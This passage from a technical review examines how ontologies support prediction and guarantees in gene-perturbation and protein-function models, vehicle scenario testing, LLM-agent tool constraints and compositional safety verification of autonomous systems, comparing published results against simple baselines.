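GEARS links each gene to the genes most similar to it. It represents each gene's perturbation as a list of numbers, and a graph neural network mixes each list with those of the linked genes. Training on A and B therefore also affects the prediction for U. For a pair of genes, GEARS sums the two lists and passes the result through another network, so the predicted effect of the pair can differ from the sum of the single effects.

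Roohani and colleagues compared their deep model with a second one (CPA), a method that spreads effects linearly through a network of genes, and a prediction of no change. On the 20 genes whose expression changed most, they reported 30% to 50% lower error than these alternatives for unseen single genes, and 53% lower error for pairs in which neither gene had been perturbed in training. None of the alternatives simply predicts the average effect of the training perturbations, a method that later proved hard to beat.

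GEARS was also less accurate for genes with few connections in the ontology graph. It produces an uncertainty score that tends to be higher when its predictions are worse, which helps rank predictions but doesn't bound their error.

### New pairs and simple addition

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep-learning models with much simpler methods. Five of the seven, including scGPT and scFoundation, were foundation models, which are trained on data from large collections of cells before being adapted to a particular task. The other two were GEARS and CPA.

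The test on pairs used data from an experiment by Thomas Norman and colleagues, who raised the expression of 100 single genes and 124 gene pairs in K562 leukaemia cells. Each model trained on all the single perturbations and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other 62 pairs. The comparison used five random splits of the pairs.

The additive baseline was the prediction from the earlier section on new combinations, so it used only the single perturbations and the unperturbed cells. Expression is on a logarithmic scale here, so if perturbation A doubles a gene's expression and perturbation B triples it, the baseline predicts six times the original level for the two combined.

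All seven deep models had substantially higher error than this rule on the 1,000 most highly expressed genes. The result was the same for other selections of genes and for a correlation-based measure. The deep models could learn how effects combine from 62 measured pairs, which the additive rule did not use. To reduce the risk of misusing the models, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the original developers to review their code. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made the results worse.

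### Finding interactions

A low average error does not help to find the pairs that behave unexpectedly. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues looked for these pairs by comparing each measured expression value with the additive prediction. Of the 124,000 values (1,000 genes for each of 124 pairs), 5,035, or about 4%, differed from the prediction by more than noise would explain and were counted as interactions. An estimated 5% of these are false discoveries.

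They gave names to the interactions in which both single perturbations changed a gene's expression in the same direction:

| Interaction | Combined effect | Share of all values |
|---|---|---|
| Buffering | smaller than the additive prediction, but in the same direction | 2.3% |
| Synergistic | larger than the additive prediction | 0.6% |
| Opposite | in the other direction from both single effects | 0% |

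By definition, the additive rule predicts no interactions. The deep models can predict interactions, but none identified them better than a baseline that predicts no change from unperturbed cells.

The "no change" baseline performs better than one might expect. Suppose perturbations A and B separately raise a gene's expression by 2 and 1 units on the logarithmic scale. The additive prediction for the combination is a rise of 3, while the baseline predicts 0, and this gap counts as a predicted buffering interaction. The baseline therefore predicts buffering wherever the single effects have a large sum, which is where strong buffering is possible.

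The deep models mostly predicted buffering too. They rarely predicted synergy, and were seldom right when they did. For most genes, the predictions of scGPT and two other foundation models did not vary across perturbations, and those of GEARS and scFoundation varied much less than the measurements. This resembles the drift towards a constant that Kang and colleagues found in image and text models, although the cause may be different.

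### Genes that nobody has perturbed

The additive rule needs measurements of both genes separately, so it can't predict the effect of an unseen gene. For this task, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used three data sets from two cell lines, in which experimenters had lowered the expression of individual genes. One baseline predicted the average expression over all training perturbations, whatever the new gene was. Another was a linear model:

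Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Y is a table of expression values, with a row for each measured gene and a column for each perturbation. Each row of G describes a measured gene with ten numbers, and each row of P does the same for a perturbation. b is the average expression of each gene. Training fits the matrix W, which links the gene descriptions to the perturbation descriptions.

The matrix G has one row per gene and comes from the main patterns of variation in the training data. To predict the effect of perturbing an unseen gene, the model uses that gene's row of G. The row is available because experimenters measure a gene's expression even when they perturb a different gene. The model therefore doesn't need an ontology, but it can't make predictions for genes whose expression nobody measured.

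None of the deep models consistently beat either baseline. The linear model matched or beat GEARS when it used perturbation descriptions derived from the ontology annotations in GEARS. Whatever useful information the annotations contain, GEARS's more complicated network did not extract more of it than the linear model did.

One version of the linear model did consistently beat everything else. It took its description of each perturbation from a separate experiment, which helped more than what the foundation models had learned from unperturbed cells. That experiment used the other cell line for two of the data sets and the same cell line for the third. So someone had already perturbed each gene, and for the third data set they had done so in the same cell line. The predictions were better for genes that behaved similarly in the two cell lines.

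### The shift that all perturbations share

Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, found that different perturbations often change cells in similar ways, which helps explain why the average is so hard to beat. In one set of retinal cells, 46% of perturbed cells were in G1, the growth phase before DNA copying, compared with 25% of unperturbed cells. Many perturbations damage these cells' chromosomes, which stops the cells from dividing. A model could predict this common response without any information about the perturbed gene.

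For example, suppose perturbation A changes two genes by (3, 1) and perturbation B changes them by (3, −1). The average change is (3, 0), and its cosine similarity to either true change is 0.95, so a model that always predicts the average appears nearly perfect. After subtracting the average from everything, the true changes are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the prediction is (0, 0), which contains no information about either.

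Viñas Torné and colleagues measured the same similarity in ten data sets. It averaged 0.41 over all ten, 0.50 in the data from Norman and colleagues, and 0.76 in a data set often used in benchmarks. The models scored higher on data sets with more similar perturbations. Across data sets, the correlation between this similarity and the models' typical score was 0.95 for GEARS and 0.91 for scGPT.

Their remedy is to compare cells with the average perturbed cell instead of unperturbed cells. All the methods then scored poorly on unseen single genes, with scGPT marginally ahead. For pairs in which neither gene had been perturbed in training, only GEARS and scGPT made predictions that did not correlate negatively with the measurements. This is weak evidence that prior knowledge helps, because a method can avoid a negative correlation without predicting well.

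The results were more clearly positive for broad effects. In a genome-wide screen, scGPT was especially good at predicting the effects of perturbing genes for core processes such as protein production. It could also partly distinguish unseen perturbations that destabilise chromosomes from those that don't, with an AUROC of 0.73. This accuracy may be enough to help choose which genes to study next.

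Viñas Torné and colleagues acknowledge that the new measure ignores the strength of an effect, depends on which cells serve as the reference, and is of limited use for weak perturbations. It also gives no reason to dismiss the earlier comparison, which mainly used the distance between predicted and measured expression. Distances don't depend on a reference population, and scores based on them did not show the same inflation in the ten data sets.

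### Models reported to beat the baselines

PerturbNet, Yu and colleagues' model, also uses the Gene Ontology. It describes each gene by 15,988 yes-or-no annotations, and a pair of genes by all the annotations that either gene has. One network compresses this description, and another maps the compressed version to a distribution of cell states. Yu and colleagues tested PerturbNet on the data from Norman and colleagues, including genes absent from training. The table shows median R², for which 1 is a perfect score.

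| Method | All genes | The 50 genes that changed most |
|---|---|---|
| PerturbNet | 0.942 | 0.629 |
| Cells taken from the training perturbations | 0.930 | 0.430 |
| Linear model | 0.891 | 0.561 |
| GEARS | 0.858 | 0.513 |
| Average of the training data | −0.097 | −1.447 |

The scores for all genes are nearly useless for comparing methods, because cells from other perturbations score almost as well as PerturbNet's predictions. The second column is more informative. PerturbNet scores modestly better than the linear model there, although the two were similar in one or two of the five splits.

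The last row is puzzling. A large sample of training cells has nearly the same average expression as the training data, so the two baselines should score about the same. Their very different scores suggest that Yu and colleagues calculated the average on a different scale, in which case their average isn't the strong baseline from the other studies. The table also omits the additive rule, which would be the natural comparison for pairs whose genes were each perturbed alone in the training data.

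Zhu and Li (2025), in *Scouter predicts transcriptional responses to genetic perturbations with large language model embeddings*, replace the ontology with text. They argue that few pairs of genes share annotations and that some genes are missing from the graph. Their model, Scouter, uses a language model's numerical representation of each gene's written description. Its error on single-gene perturbations, averaged over five data sets, was 51% of GEARS's. It could also make predictions for genes missing from the graph, such as *TIMM23*.

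Zhu and Li compared Scouter mainly with GEARS and a similar model called biolord, and also tested it against foundation models. GEARS had already done worse than simple baselines, so halving its error doesn't show whether Scouter would beat those baselines. GEARS improved only modestly when Zhu and Li gave it the same text representations, so the text doesn't fully explain Scouter's improvement over GEARS.

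The value of the annotations also depends on the outcome being predicted. Jin, Sverchkov and colleagues (2026), in *A graph-based learning approach to predict the effects of gene perturbations*, built a graph with the same Jaccard index and predicted whether perturbing a gene would affect four outcomes, including cholesterol regulation and the replication of influenza virus. The average AUROC was 0.72 when the models also had other information about the genes. Ontology annotations were the most useful single type of evidence for predicting effects on mitochondrial protein levels, but information about where in the cell a gene's product is found was more useful for cholesterol regulation.

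### Predicting a protein function from its definition

For proteins, the ontology can do more than measure similarity, because its axioms define unseen classes. More than 20,000 of its classes have fewer than 100 proteins with experimental evidence, and many have none. Zero-shot prediction means predicting a class that has no training examples, using only side information such as its definition.

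Kulmanov and Hoehndorf's model DeepGOZero uses the definitions of protein functions to predict functions that no training protein has. For example, a protein has "serine-type endopeptidase inhibitor activity" if it is a molecular function regulator that negatively regulates serine-type endopeptidase activity. (Endopeptidases are enzymes that cut other proteins.) Even if the training data includes no protein with this function, it includes many examples of regulators, of these enzymes and of negative regulation in general.

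DeepGOZero represents each class as a ball in a space with 1,024 dimensions and each relation as a displacement in that space. Training moves the balls so that they fit the axioms. If every c is a d, the ball for c should lie inside the ball for d, and the penalty (leaving out a small margin) is

max(0, ‖c − d‖ + r_c − r_d)

where c and d are now the centres of the balls and r_c and r_d their radii. If the centres are 2 apart and the radii are 2 and 5, the smaller ball is inside the larger one and the penalty is 0. If the smaller ball's radius were 4, it would stick out and the penalty would be 1. Other penalties handle axioms with relations, such as "negatively regulates".

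A neural network converts a list of a protein's known domains (recurring segments of its sequence) into a point p in the same space. The score for class c is

σ(p · (h + c) + r_c)

where h is the displacement for the relation "has function", and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A class without training proteins still has a ball, because the axioms connect it to classes that do have them.

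The axioms limit the ball's position but don't fix it exactly, so the score is not a logical deduction. The scores may also be inconsistent with the hierarchy. Suppose, in two dimensions, the ball for d has centre (0, 0) and radius 5, and the ball for c has centre (2, 0) and radius 2. The penalty is zero, but if p is (3, 0) and h is (−2, 0), the score is 0.88 for c and 0.27 for d. With a threshold of 0.5, the output would include c but not d, and a layer like the one in the previous section would have to correct it.

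### Definitions in words and positions in the hierarchy

*STAR-GO* (Akca, Özgür and colleagues, 2025) tests how well several kinds of information about a class transfer to classes without training examples. The STAR-GO model represents each class as a list of numbers and matches it with a representation of the protein's sequence. One version takes the numbers from the class's written definition, another from its position in the hierarchy, and a third from both.

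The training labels excluded 16 classes, the same ones that Kulmanov and Hoehndorf had held out. The table shows the AUROC for each class when no training protein had that label.

| Held-out class | Kind | Text | Hierarchy | Both | DeepGOZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription repressor | function | 0.944 | 0.557 | 0.891 | 0.257 |
| Transcription activator | function | 0.949 | 0.508 | 0.938 | 0.574 |
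| Structural part of ribosome | function | 0.915 | 0.301 | 0.923 | 0.400 |
| Serine-type endopeptidase inhibitor | function | 0.884 | 0.807 | 0.742 | 0.972 |
| GTPase activator | function | 0.907 | 0.750 | 0.904 | 0.847 |
| Regulation of alternative splicing | process | 0.988 | 0.957 | 0.973 | 0.855 |
| More interferon-gamma production | process | 0.895 | 0.948 | 0.895 | 0.870 |
| More interleukin-6 production | process | 0.889 | 0.957 | 0.895 | 0.719 |
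| More tumour necrosis factor production | process | 0.883 | 0.930 | 0.900 | 0.861 |
| More JNK signalling | process | 0.960 | 0.923 | 0.949 | 0.855 |
| More protein kinase B signalling | process | 0.942 | 0.913 | 0.893 | 0.772 |
| More heat production in the cold | process | 0.779 | 0.811 | 0.734 | 0.637 |
| Mitochondrial large ribosomal subunit | location | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.889 |
| Cytosolic large ribosomal subunit | location | 0.937 | 0.950 | 0.989 | 0.898 |
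| Polysomal ribosome | location | 0.963 | 0.930 | 0.940 | 0.858 |
| Ficolin-1-rich granule lumen | location | 0.806 | 0.903 | 0.675 | 0.653 |

The averages are 0.91 for text, 0.82 for the hierarchy, 0.89 for both together and 0.74 for DeepGOZero. Akca and colleagues conclude that text transfers better to new classes, but its whole advantage over the hierarchy comes from the five molecular functions, where text averages 0.92 and the hierarchy 0.58. For the other 11 classes, the hierarchy is slightly ahead, at 0.93 to 0.91.

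An example from the paper suggests why text helps with molecular functions. A protein must bind the molecule ATP to split it, but "ATP binding" and "ATP hydrolysis activity" share only the most general class in the hierarchy. Their similarity is 0.29 in the hierarchy-based version and 0.69 in the text-based one. When training examples were available, the hierarchy still helped. The text-based version did much worse than the others, and the combined version usually did best.

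DeepGOZero had the best score of all for the endopeptidase inhibitor, whose definition is very informative. The review *Artificial Intelligence Powers Protein Functional Annotation* (2026) notes that DeepGOZero depends on how complete and informative the axioms are. DeepGOZero scored 0.257 for the transcription repressor, so it usually ranked proteins with the function below proteins without it. Its successor, DeepGO-SE, scored 0.995 for the structural part of the ribosome with training examples and 0.066 without them.

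Even the high scores can make these models look better than they are. On biological processes with training examples, STAR-GO had an AUROC of 0.989, but the area under its precision-recall curve was 0.288, because few proteins have any given function and false alarms outnumber correct predictions. The test in *A unified multimodal model for generalizable zero-shot and supervised protein function prediction* (2026) is easier than real use, because its model matches 10 to 12 proteins with the same number of new classes, whereas a biologist with an unknown protein may have to consider thousands of classes.

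### Why similarity does not limit the error

In the invented example, gene A is the closest neighbour of gene U, with a similarity of 0.6. Their annotations differ only in that one gene is annotated with positive regulation of cell division and the other with negative regulation. Perturbing them could therefore have opposite effects on dividing cells, and a prediction for U based on A would then have the wrong sign.

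A limit on the error would need an assumption such as

|effect of U − effect of A| ≤ L × (1 − J(U, A))

with a known value of L. Plaut and colleagues make a similar assumption when their agent copies a mentor's action from a nearby case. Nothing in the Gene Ontology supplies L, because its axioms state what genes do, not how much expression changes when someone perturbs them. Researchers could estimate L from genes they have already perturbed, but they would have to assume that it also holds for the rest. The similarity itself partly reflects how thoroughly people have studied each gene, so a gene with few annotations may seem unlike every other gene simply because nobody has looked at it.

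The additive rule has an error bound if the interactions have a known maximum size. No such maximum is known for genes in general, and the rule's low average error doesn't provide one, because the rule can be very accurate on 96% of the values and wrong on the 4% that show interactions, which may be the ones that matter most. For example, someone looking for two drugs that kill cancer cells only in combination wants a synergistic effect, which the additive rule can't predict and the deep models rarely predicted correctly.

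Roohani and colleagues suggest using predictions to decide which experiments to run. This is sensible, because a false prediction of synergy leads only to an unnecessary experiment. A missed synergy is harder to notice, since a gene pair ranked at the bottom of the list may never be tested. Testing some pairs at random would at least show how often the model misses synergies.

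## Ontologies outside biology, from vehicle testing to language-model agents

Biology is a favourable case for ontologies because its vocabulary is large and laboratories can check predictions. Even so, the ontology did not limit the error for an unseen gene. Engineers also use ontologies to test automated vehicles, and software developers use them to constrain language-model agents. In both fields, the vocabularies are less complete and the outcomes are often harder to check.

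### Dividing driving conditions into classes

A vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which its automated driving system is meant to work, such as particular roads, weather and times of day. An ontology of the domain lists the things that can occur there, their attributes and the possible values of each attribute. Choosing one value for each attribute defines a class of situations, and every situation the ontology can describe belongs to exactly one class.

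*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) treats each class as an abstract test case. A class might specify a "fast" speed, meaning 50 to 150 km/h. A program randomly picks a speed in that range, along with values for the other attributes, and passes them to a simulator, which can render the scene as images for an obstacle detector.

Suppose the ontology for a driverless bus has three attributes: temperature (warm or cold), precipitation (none, rain or snow) and light (day or night). These give 12 combinations. An axiom that it never snows when it is warm removes 2, leaving 10 classes.

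Ten classes are easy to test, but ten attributes with four values each would give more than a million. A common shortcut is pairwise testing, in which every possible pair of values has to occur in at least one test. For the bus, six tests are enough:

- cold, snow, day
- cold, snow, night
- warm, dry, day
- cold, dry, night
- warm, rain, night
- cold, rain, day

Four classes remain untested, including cold rain at night. If ice on the camera causes detection errors only in the dark, the bus could pass all six tests and still fail in cold rain at night. Pairwise testing therefore does not bound the effects of interactions among three attributes.

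### From coverage to a failure rate

Even testing every class doesn't show how often the bus will fail in use, because some classes are much more common than others. Wiesbrock therefore assigns each class a probability of occurrence. An engineer enters how often each value occurs, for example from weather records, along with any known dependencies between attributes. An algorithm then calculates probabilities for the combinations of values.

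Suppose it is warm 75% of the time, rainy 19% and snowy 5%, and 80% of the bus's operating hours are in daylight. If the attributes are otherwise as independent as the axiom allows, the ten classes have these probabilities:

| Weather | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and dry | 48% | 12% |
| Warm and rainy | 12% | 3% |
| Cold and dry | 12.8% | 3.2% |
| Cold and rainy | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Cold and snowy | 4% | 1% |

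Suppose the detector misses 20% of obstacles in snow and 1% otherwise. Testing all ten classes equally would give an average failure rate of 4.8%, because two of the classes are snowy. Drawing tests in proportion to the classes' probabilities would give 1.95%, the rate to expect in use.

The probabilities also make it possible to calculate how many tests are enough. To estimate a failure rate of about p to within d, with 95% confidence, engineers need roughly

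n = (1.96/d)² × p

random tests. For a rate of 2%, to within half a percentage point, this is about 3,100 tests. Only about 150 of them would be in snow, so the estimate for snow alone would be much rougher, at 20% give or take 6 points.

A detector's average failure rate can be acceptable even when its rate for one group is not. Wiesbrock describes a detector that is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. If it misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million, and the two groups are equally common, its average is about one in 100 million, so it meets the requirement. Wiesbrock proposes applying the limit to each group separately. This is right, but showing such a low rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 million tests without a failure for each group.

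Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, report an experiment with a network that recognises attributes of pedestrians. The developer reported an accuracy of about 95.5%. Test sets that gave every combination of attributes equal weight produced clearly different results. Sets that matched how often each attribute occurs came much closer to the developer's figure, and sets that also matched the dependencies between attributes came closer still. However, all the test images came from the data set used for training, so the experiment shows that weighting can reproduce the developer's figure, but not that the figure holds on real streets.

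The evidence for vehicles is more limited. Wiesbrock models a simplified railway, with tracks, signals, weather and crossing roads, and leaves an in-depth trial on a concrete AI system to future work.

### What the classes leave out

The method relies on what Wiesbrock calls the uniformity hypothesis, that the system is equally likely to fail on any two situations in the same class. If this held, engineers could reuse test results after a distribution shift. For example, if the bus moved to a mountain route where it snows half the time, they could calculate its new failure rate as 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 1% = 10.5% without further tests.

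That calculation fails if snow on the mountain is heavier. Suppose the detector misses 10% of obstacles in light snow and 60% in heavy snow, and 80% of the snow on the original route was light. Its average miss rate on that route was 20%, but it would be 60% on a route where all the snow is heavy. The ontology puts both routes in the same class because it has only one term for snow.

Splitting the class in two would fix this problem, but situations within each new class would still differ. Wiesbrock acknowledges that systematically refining an ontology to the point where the hypothesis holds is hardly possible, and recommends making the classes as fine as practical. Finer classes also need more tests. In an example from Wiesbrock and Großmann, checking a claimed failure rate of 5%, give or take half a percentage point, takes 9,326 tests for one class, even with a 20% risk of error in either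 direction.

Some situations don't fit any class. The bus ontology has no value for hail, so no test drawn from it will include hail, and the ten probabilities add up to 100% without it. The omission of fog is harder to notice, because a foggy morning fits "cold, dry, day" and the tests may contain only clear mornings. Drawing more tests from the same ontology would not reveal either omission. Recordings from real journeys might reveal them, if someone checks which recordings the vocabulary describes badly.

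### Tools that reject invalid entries

An ontology can restrict what a language-model agent writes. *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents* (Zhou, Butler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts chemical recipes from scientific papers and stores them in a database. One language model reads the ontology and writes software tools, which are the only way to add or change entries. Another model reads the papers and uses the tools. If an entry breaks a rule, the tool rejects it and returns an explanation.

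For example, a paper described a mixture as "heated at 120 C". The agent entered 120 with the unit "C", and the tool returned a message that the ontology permits only "degree Celsius" and "kelvin". The agent corrected the unit, and the tool accepted the entry.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 30 papers about metal–organic polyhedra, a class of cage-like molecules, and compared its output with 6,705 human-annotated items. In the table, precision is the share of extracted items that were correct, and recall is the share of annotated items that the system found. The F1 score combines the two. The last column shows the result with the rule checks and error messages disabled.

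| Information | Annotated items | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 without checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of the recipe | 4,940 | 0.831 | 0.855 | 0.843 | 0.572 |
| Characterisation of the product | 926 | 0.868 | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.788 |
| Chemicals used | 675 | 1.000 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| Building units of the product | 164 | 0.762 | 0.780 | 0.771 | 0.768 |

The checks helped a lot with recipe steps, which have to be complete and in order, and hardly at all with the rest. Part of the gain may be in form more than content, because the scoring counted an item from the paper as missing if it was not in the expected place in the database.

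About one in six extracted details of the recipe steps was also wrong, because the tools can accept an entry that has a permitted unit and a plausible number but doesn't match the paper. Precision for chemicals was perfect, but recall was 58%, so the system missed 282 of the 675 chemicals. Even the guarantee that entries follow the rules depends on the tools' code, which a language model wrote.

Zhou and colleagues point out that they tested only one ontology and one collection of papers. They did not test what happens when the ontology changes or when the system moves to another scientific field.

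### Ontologies in the prompt

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, studied a looser use of ontologies on a commercial platform for business agents. Their ontologies describe an industry's terms, measures and regulations, the priorities of roles such as product manager, and how work passes between roles. The platform inserts the relevant parts into the agent's prompt as text.

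The experiment used 50 tasks from five industries, two of them in Vietnam, and ran each task three times under each of four conditions. The agent received no background, eight plain paragraphs about the industry, the structured ontology, or the ontology with a second model that assessed the answer. Three models each completed 600 runs. Claude Sonnet 4, the main model in the study, graded all the answers from 0 to 1. The table shows the grades it gave its own answers.

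| Industry | No background | Plain text | Ontology | Ontology and assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial technology | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Insurance | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Healthcare | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Vietnamese banking | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Vietnamese insurance | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Background information clearly helped, especially on the Vietnamese industries, which the models probably knew less about. There is little evidence that the ontology's structure helped, since plain text did as well or better on average. The ontology was significantly better than plain text in only one case, which was keeping answers consistent with the agent's role for Gemma 4 26B, one of the smaller models.

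The last column shows roughly how much the scores vary by chance. The assessor flagged weak answers without changing them, so the last two conditions should have produced equally good answers, yet their scores for financial technology differ by 0.08. On one question, about security levels for card payments, the score fell from 1.00 without background to 0.42 with the ontology, but was 0.89 with the assessor. Tuan and Sanyal suggest that added context can displace a model's existing knowledge. The payment question is poor evidence for this, but two questions about insurance terms are better evidence because their scores fell by about 0.3 in both conditions.

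The correct answers came from the same ontologies as the background, so agents that received background had an obvious advantage. Tuan and Sanyal note that they did not check the grades against human experts, that the plain text was unusually well organised because it came from the same material, and that they studied only one platform.

The platform uses the ontology to choose what the agent reads and which tools it can use, but not to check its answers. Tuan and Sanyal propose such checks but have not built them. One would require every specialist term in an answer to be in the ontology, which would reject correct answers that use a missing term. Another would accept an answer unless the ontology implies that it is false, which would let through any false claim on a subject that the ontology doesn't cover. Both problems get worse as the vocabulary gets less complete.

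### Translating free text into symbols

All of these checks work on symbols, such as a number with a unit or the value "snow", but the original input is usually text or an image. A trained model usually has to translate that input into symbols, and it has the same weaknesses on unfamiliar inputs as any other trained model. Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge that translating free text into an ontology's formal language is error-prone.

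Suppose an office agent must never send customer records outside the company, and a user writes, "Forward the spring spreadsheet to my home address." A program that enforces this rule can block the transfer only if the translator recognises that the spreadsheet contains customer records, just as the shield relied on a network to detect pedestrians. Training the translator only on whether the final decision was right may not be enough, because it can learn a reasoning shortcut.

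Some rules need no translation because the facts they depend on are already symbols. An agent that makes payments has to send the bank an amount and an account number, so a program can block every payment above €500, however strange the conversation that led to it. The program cannot reliably block every payment to a fraudster, because the payment data doesn't show whether the recipient is one. Developers can therefore get stronger guarantees by writing rules, where possible, about the actions an agent sends to other software rather than about the meaning of what users write. The proofs about whole systems in the next section also depend on this choice.

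### Where the approach could transfer

The approach is most likely to work where four conditions hold. The ratings below are judgements of typical uses in each field, based on the evidence in this and earlier sections. A narrow task can rate higher than its field. For example, an assistant that only fills in a form with fixed options has a closed vocabulary and little text to translate.

| Condition | Biology (gene perturbations) | Driving | General assistants |
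|---|---|---|---|
| Closed vocabulary | **Mostly.** Researchers have a nearly complete list of human genes, but their annotations have gaps. | **Partly.** Developers can restrict routes and weather, but not every object that appears on the road. | **No.** Users can ask about anything. |
| Known composition rule | **Partly.** Adding effects works well on average, but nobody knows a limit on the interactions. | **Partly.** Physics predicts braking distances well, but no known rule predicts how snow and darkness together affect a detector. | **Rarely.** Steps of a program combine exactly, but the parts of an ordinary request can change each other's meaning. |
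| Reliable translation of inputs into symbols | **Yes.** Experimenters choose which gene to perturb and record it. | **Partly.** Detectors work well in familiar conditions and less reliably in unusual ones. | **Weak** for free text, **strong** for the fields of a software command. |
| Checkable outcomes | **Yes, but slowly.** Laboratories can measure gene expression, at a cost. | **Mostly.** A missed obstacle is easy to recognise in a simulator, but very rare failures need an enormous number of tests. | **Varies.** Tests can check code, while the quality of advice may never become clear. |

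## Guarantees for whole systems in open environments

Most of the guarantees so far concern a single model or rule. But a car that brakes for obstacles contains a camera, a trained network, a controller and brakes, and whether it hits anything depends on all of them and on the road. Engineers can try to prove such a system safe by proving a property of each part and combining the proofs.

### Joining proofs about components

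In assume-guarantee reasoning, each component has a proof that its outputs meet a guarantee if its inputs meet an assumption. Two of these proofs can be combined if the first component's guarantee implies the second component's assumption.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Full braking on a dry road slows it by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. A network estimates the distance to the obstacle once per metre travelled, and the controller brakes fully as soon as an estimate is 30 metres or less.

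| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The camera has a clear view in daylight. | Every estimate is within 2 metres of the true distance. |
| Braking | Every estimate is within 2 metres of the true distance, and the road is dry. | The car stops at least 2 metres before the obstacle. |

The braking proof assumes that estimates are at most 2 metres too high, so any estimate made within 28 metres of the obstacle triggers the brakes. The car makes an estimate every metre, so it starts braking with at least 27 metres left and needs only 25 to stop. Since the network guarantees the accuracy that the proof assumes, the whole car stops in time on a clear, dry day. Engineers could replace the network without redoing the braking proof if the new one gives the same guarantee.

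Now suppose fog makes the network's estimates 8 metres too high. The car starts braking with at most 22 metres left and hits the obstacle at about 25 km/h or more. Both proofs are still valid, but the fog makes the first assumption false, which makes the second assumption false too. The controller cannot detect this because it receives only a number, and an estimate of 38 metres is the same input in fog as in sunshine.

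An OOD detector could check the pictures and apply the brakes when one looks unfamiliar. Suppose the perception assumption fails on a share v of approaches, the detector misses a share m of those, and the network breaks its guarantee on a share e of the approaches where its assumption holds. If the road is dry and early braking is safe, the car fails on at most v × m + e of all approaches. If v is 1%, m is 60% and e is 0.1%, this bound is 0.7%. Using the bound requires knowing v and m, but nobody can measure m for unforeseen conditions.

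### An aircraft that steers by camera

TaxiNet is a 24-layer neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. It uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line in metres and its heading error in degrees. Nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show an aircraft two metres left of the line, so nobody can directly prove that the estimates are right.

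*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) leaves the network out of its analysis and allows the network's estimates to be arbitrarily wrong. It uses the controller and the aircraft's dynamics to derive the conditions those estimates must satisfy for the aircraft to stay safe. This gives engineers a precise requirement for the network, but no proof that the network meets it.

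*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) instead models the system as a Markov chain, with known probabilities for the next position that depend only on the current one. For example, if the network answers "left" for 98 of 100 pictures taken left of the line, the model can use a probability of 98%. A program can then calculate how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway. The study checks only two safety properties of one task, sorts the network's continuous estimates into a limited number of classes, and leaves more complex systems with continuous outputs to future work.

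A later study, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), models the network separately for each environmental condition, such as bright or dark lighting. Its model treats an error as permanent, which makes it easier to combine results for successive stretches. For example, if the risk of an error is at most 1% on a bright stretch, and at most 3% on the next, dark stretch from any position where the bright one can safely end, then the total risk is at most 4%.

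These probabilities come from recorded pictures, and 98 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 93% to 99.8%. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticises scenario-based methods for lacking guarantees that account for such limited samples. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, give each probability a range so that the verifier can allow for the worst value. They tested this on automatic braking in a driving simulator, with an existing object detector, YOLO11.

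Ranges account for having too few pictures, but not for having pictures of the wrong conditions. Recordings in bright and dark light give no information about a snow-covered taxiway. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) treats this as a separate problem and adds a step that checks whether the guarantee still holds where the system is used. That step needs data from the new environment, so it can't protect the first aircraft to taxi in snow.

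### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend proofs of this kind to powerful AI systems in general. In their proposal, introduced in the first section, the world model contains the assumptions, the specification states the required guarantee, and the verifier produces a proof or a bound that connects the assumptions to the guarantee. The guarantee covers the AI together with the hardware and other software around it.

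They argue that testing alone can find failures but can't show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Their model for something better is civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and deeper theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. (Better materials and inspections presumably helped too.)

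In open environments, redundant components can fail together more often than expected because one condition can affect them all. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two components each fail at most once in n uses, and their failures are independent, both fail at most once in n² uses. A camera and a laser scanner that each miss one obstacle in 1,000 would then both miss one in a million. But suppose they miss obstacles only in fog, which is present 1% of the time, and each independently misses 10% of obstacles in fog. Each still misses one in 1,000 overall, but both miss the same obstacle once in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate calculated by assuming that all failures are independent.

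The world model is the most demanding part of the proposal. A model of a power grid, for example, has to cover weather, demand, electronics and the AI that controls the grid. Ten parts with 100 possible states each have 10²⁰ joint states, far too many to check one by one. Checking each part against its neighbours is much less work, but only if the models of the parts are compatible. Specialists write those models in different mathematical languages and at different levels of detail.

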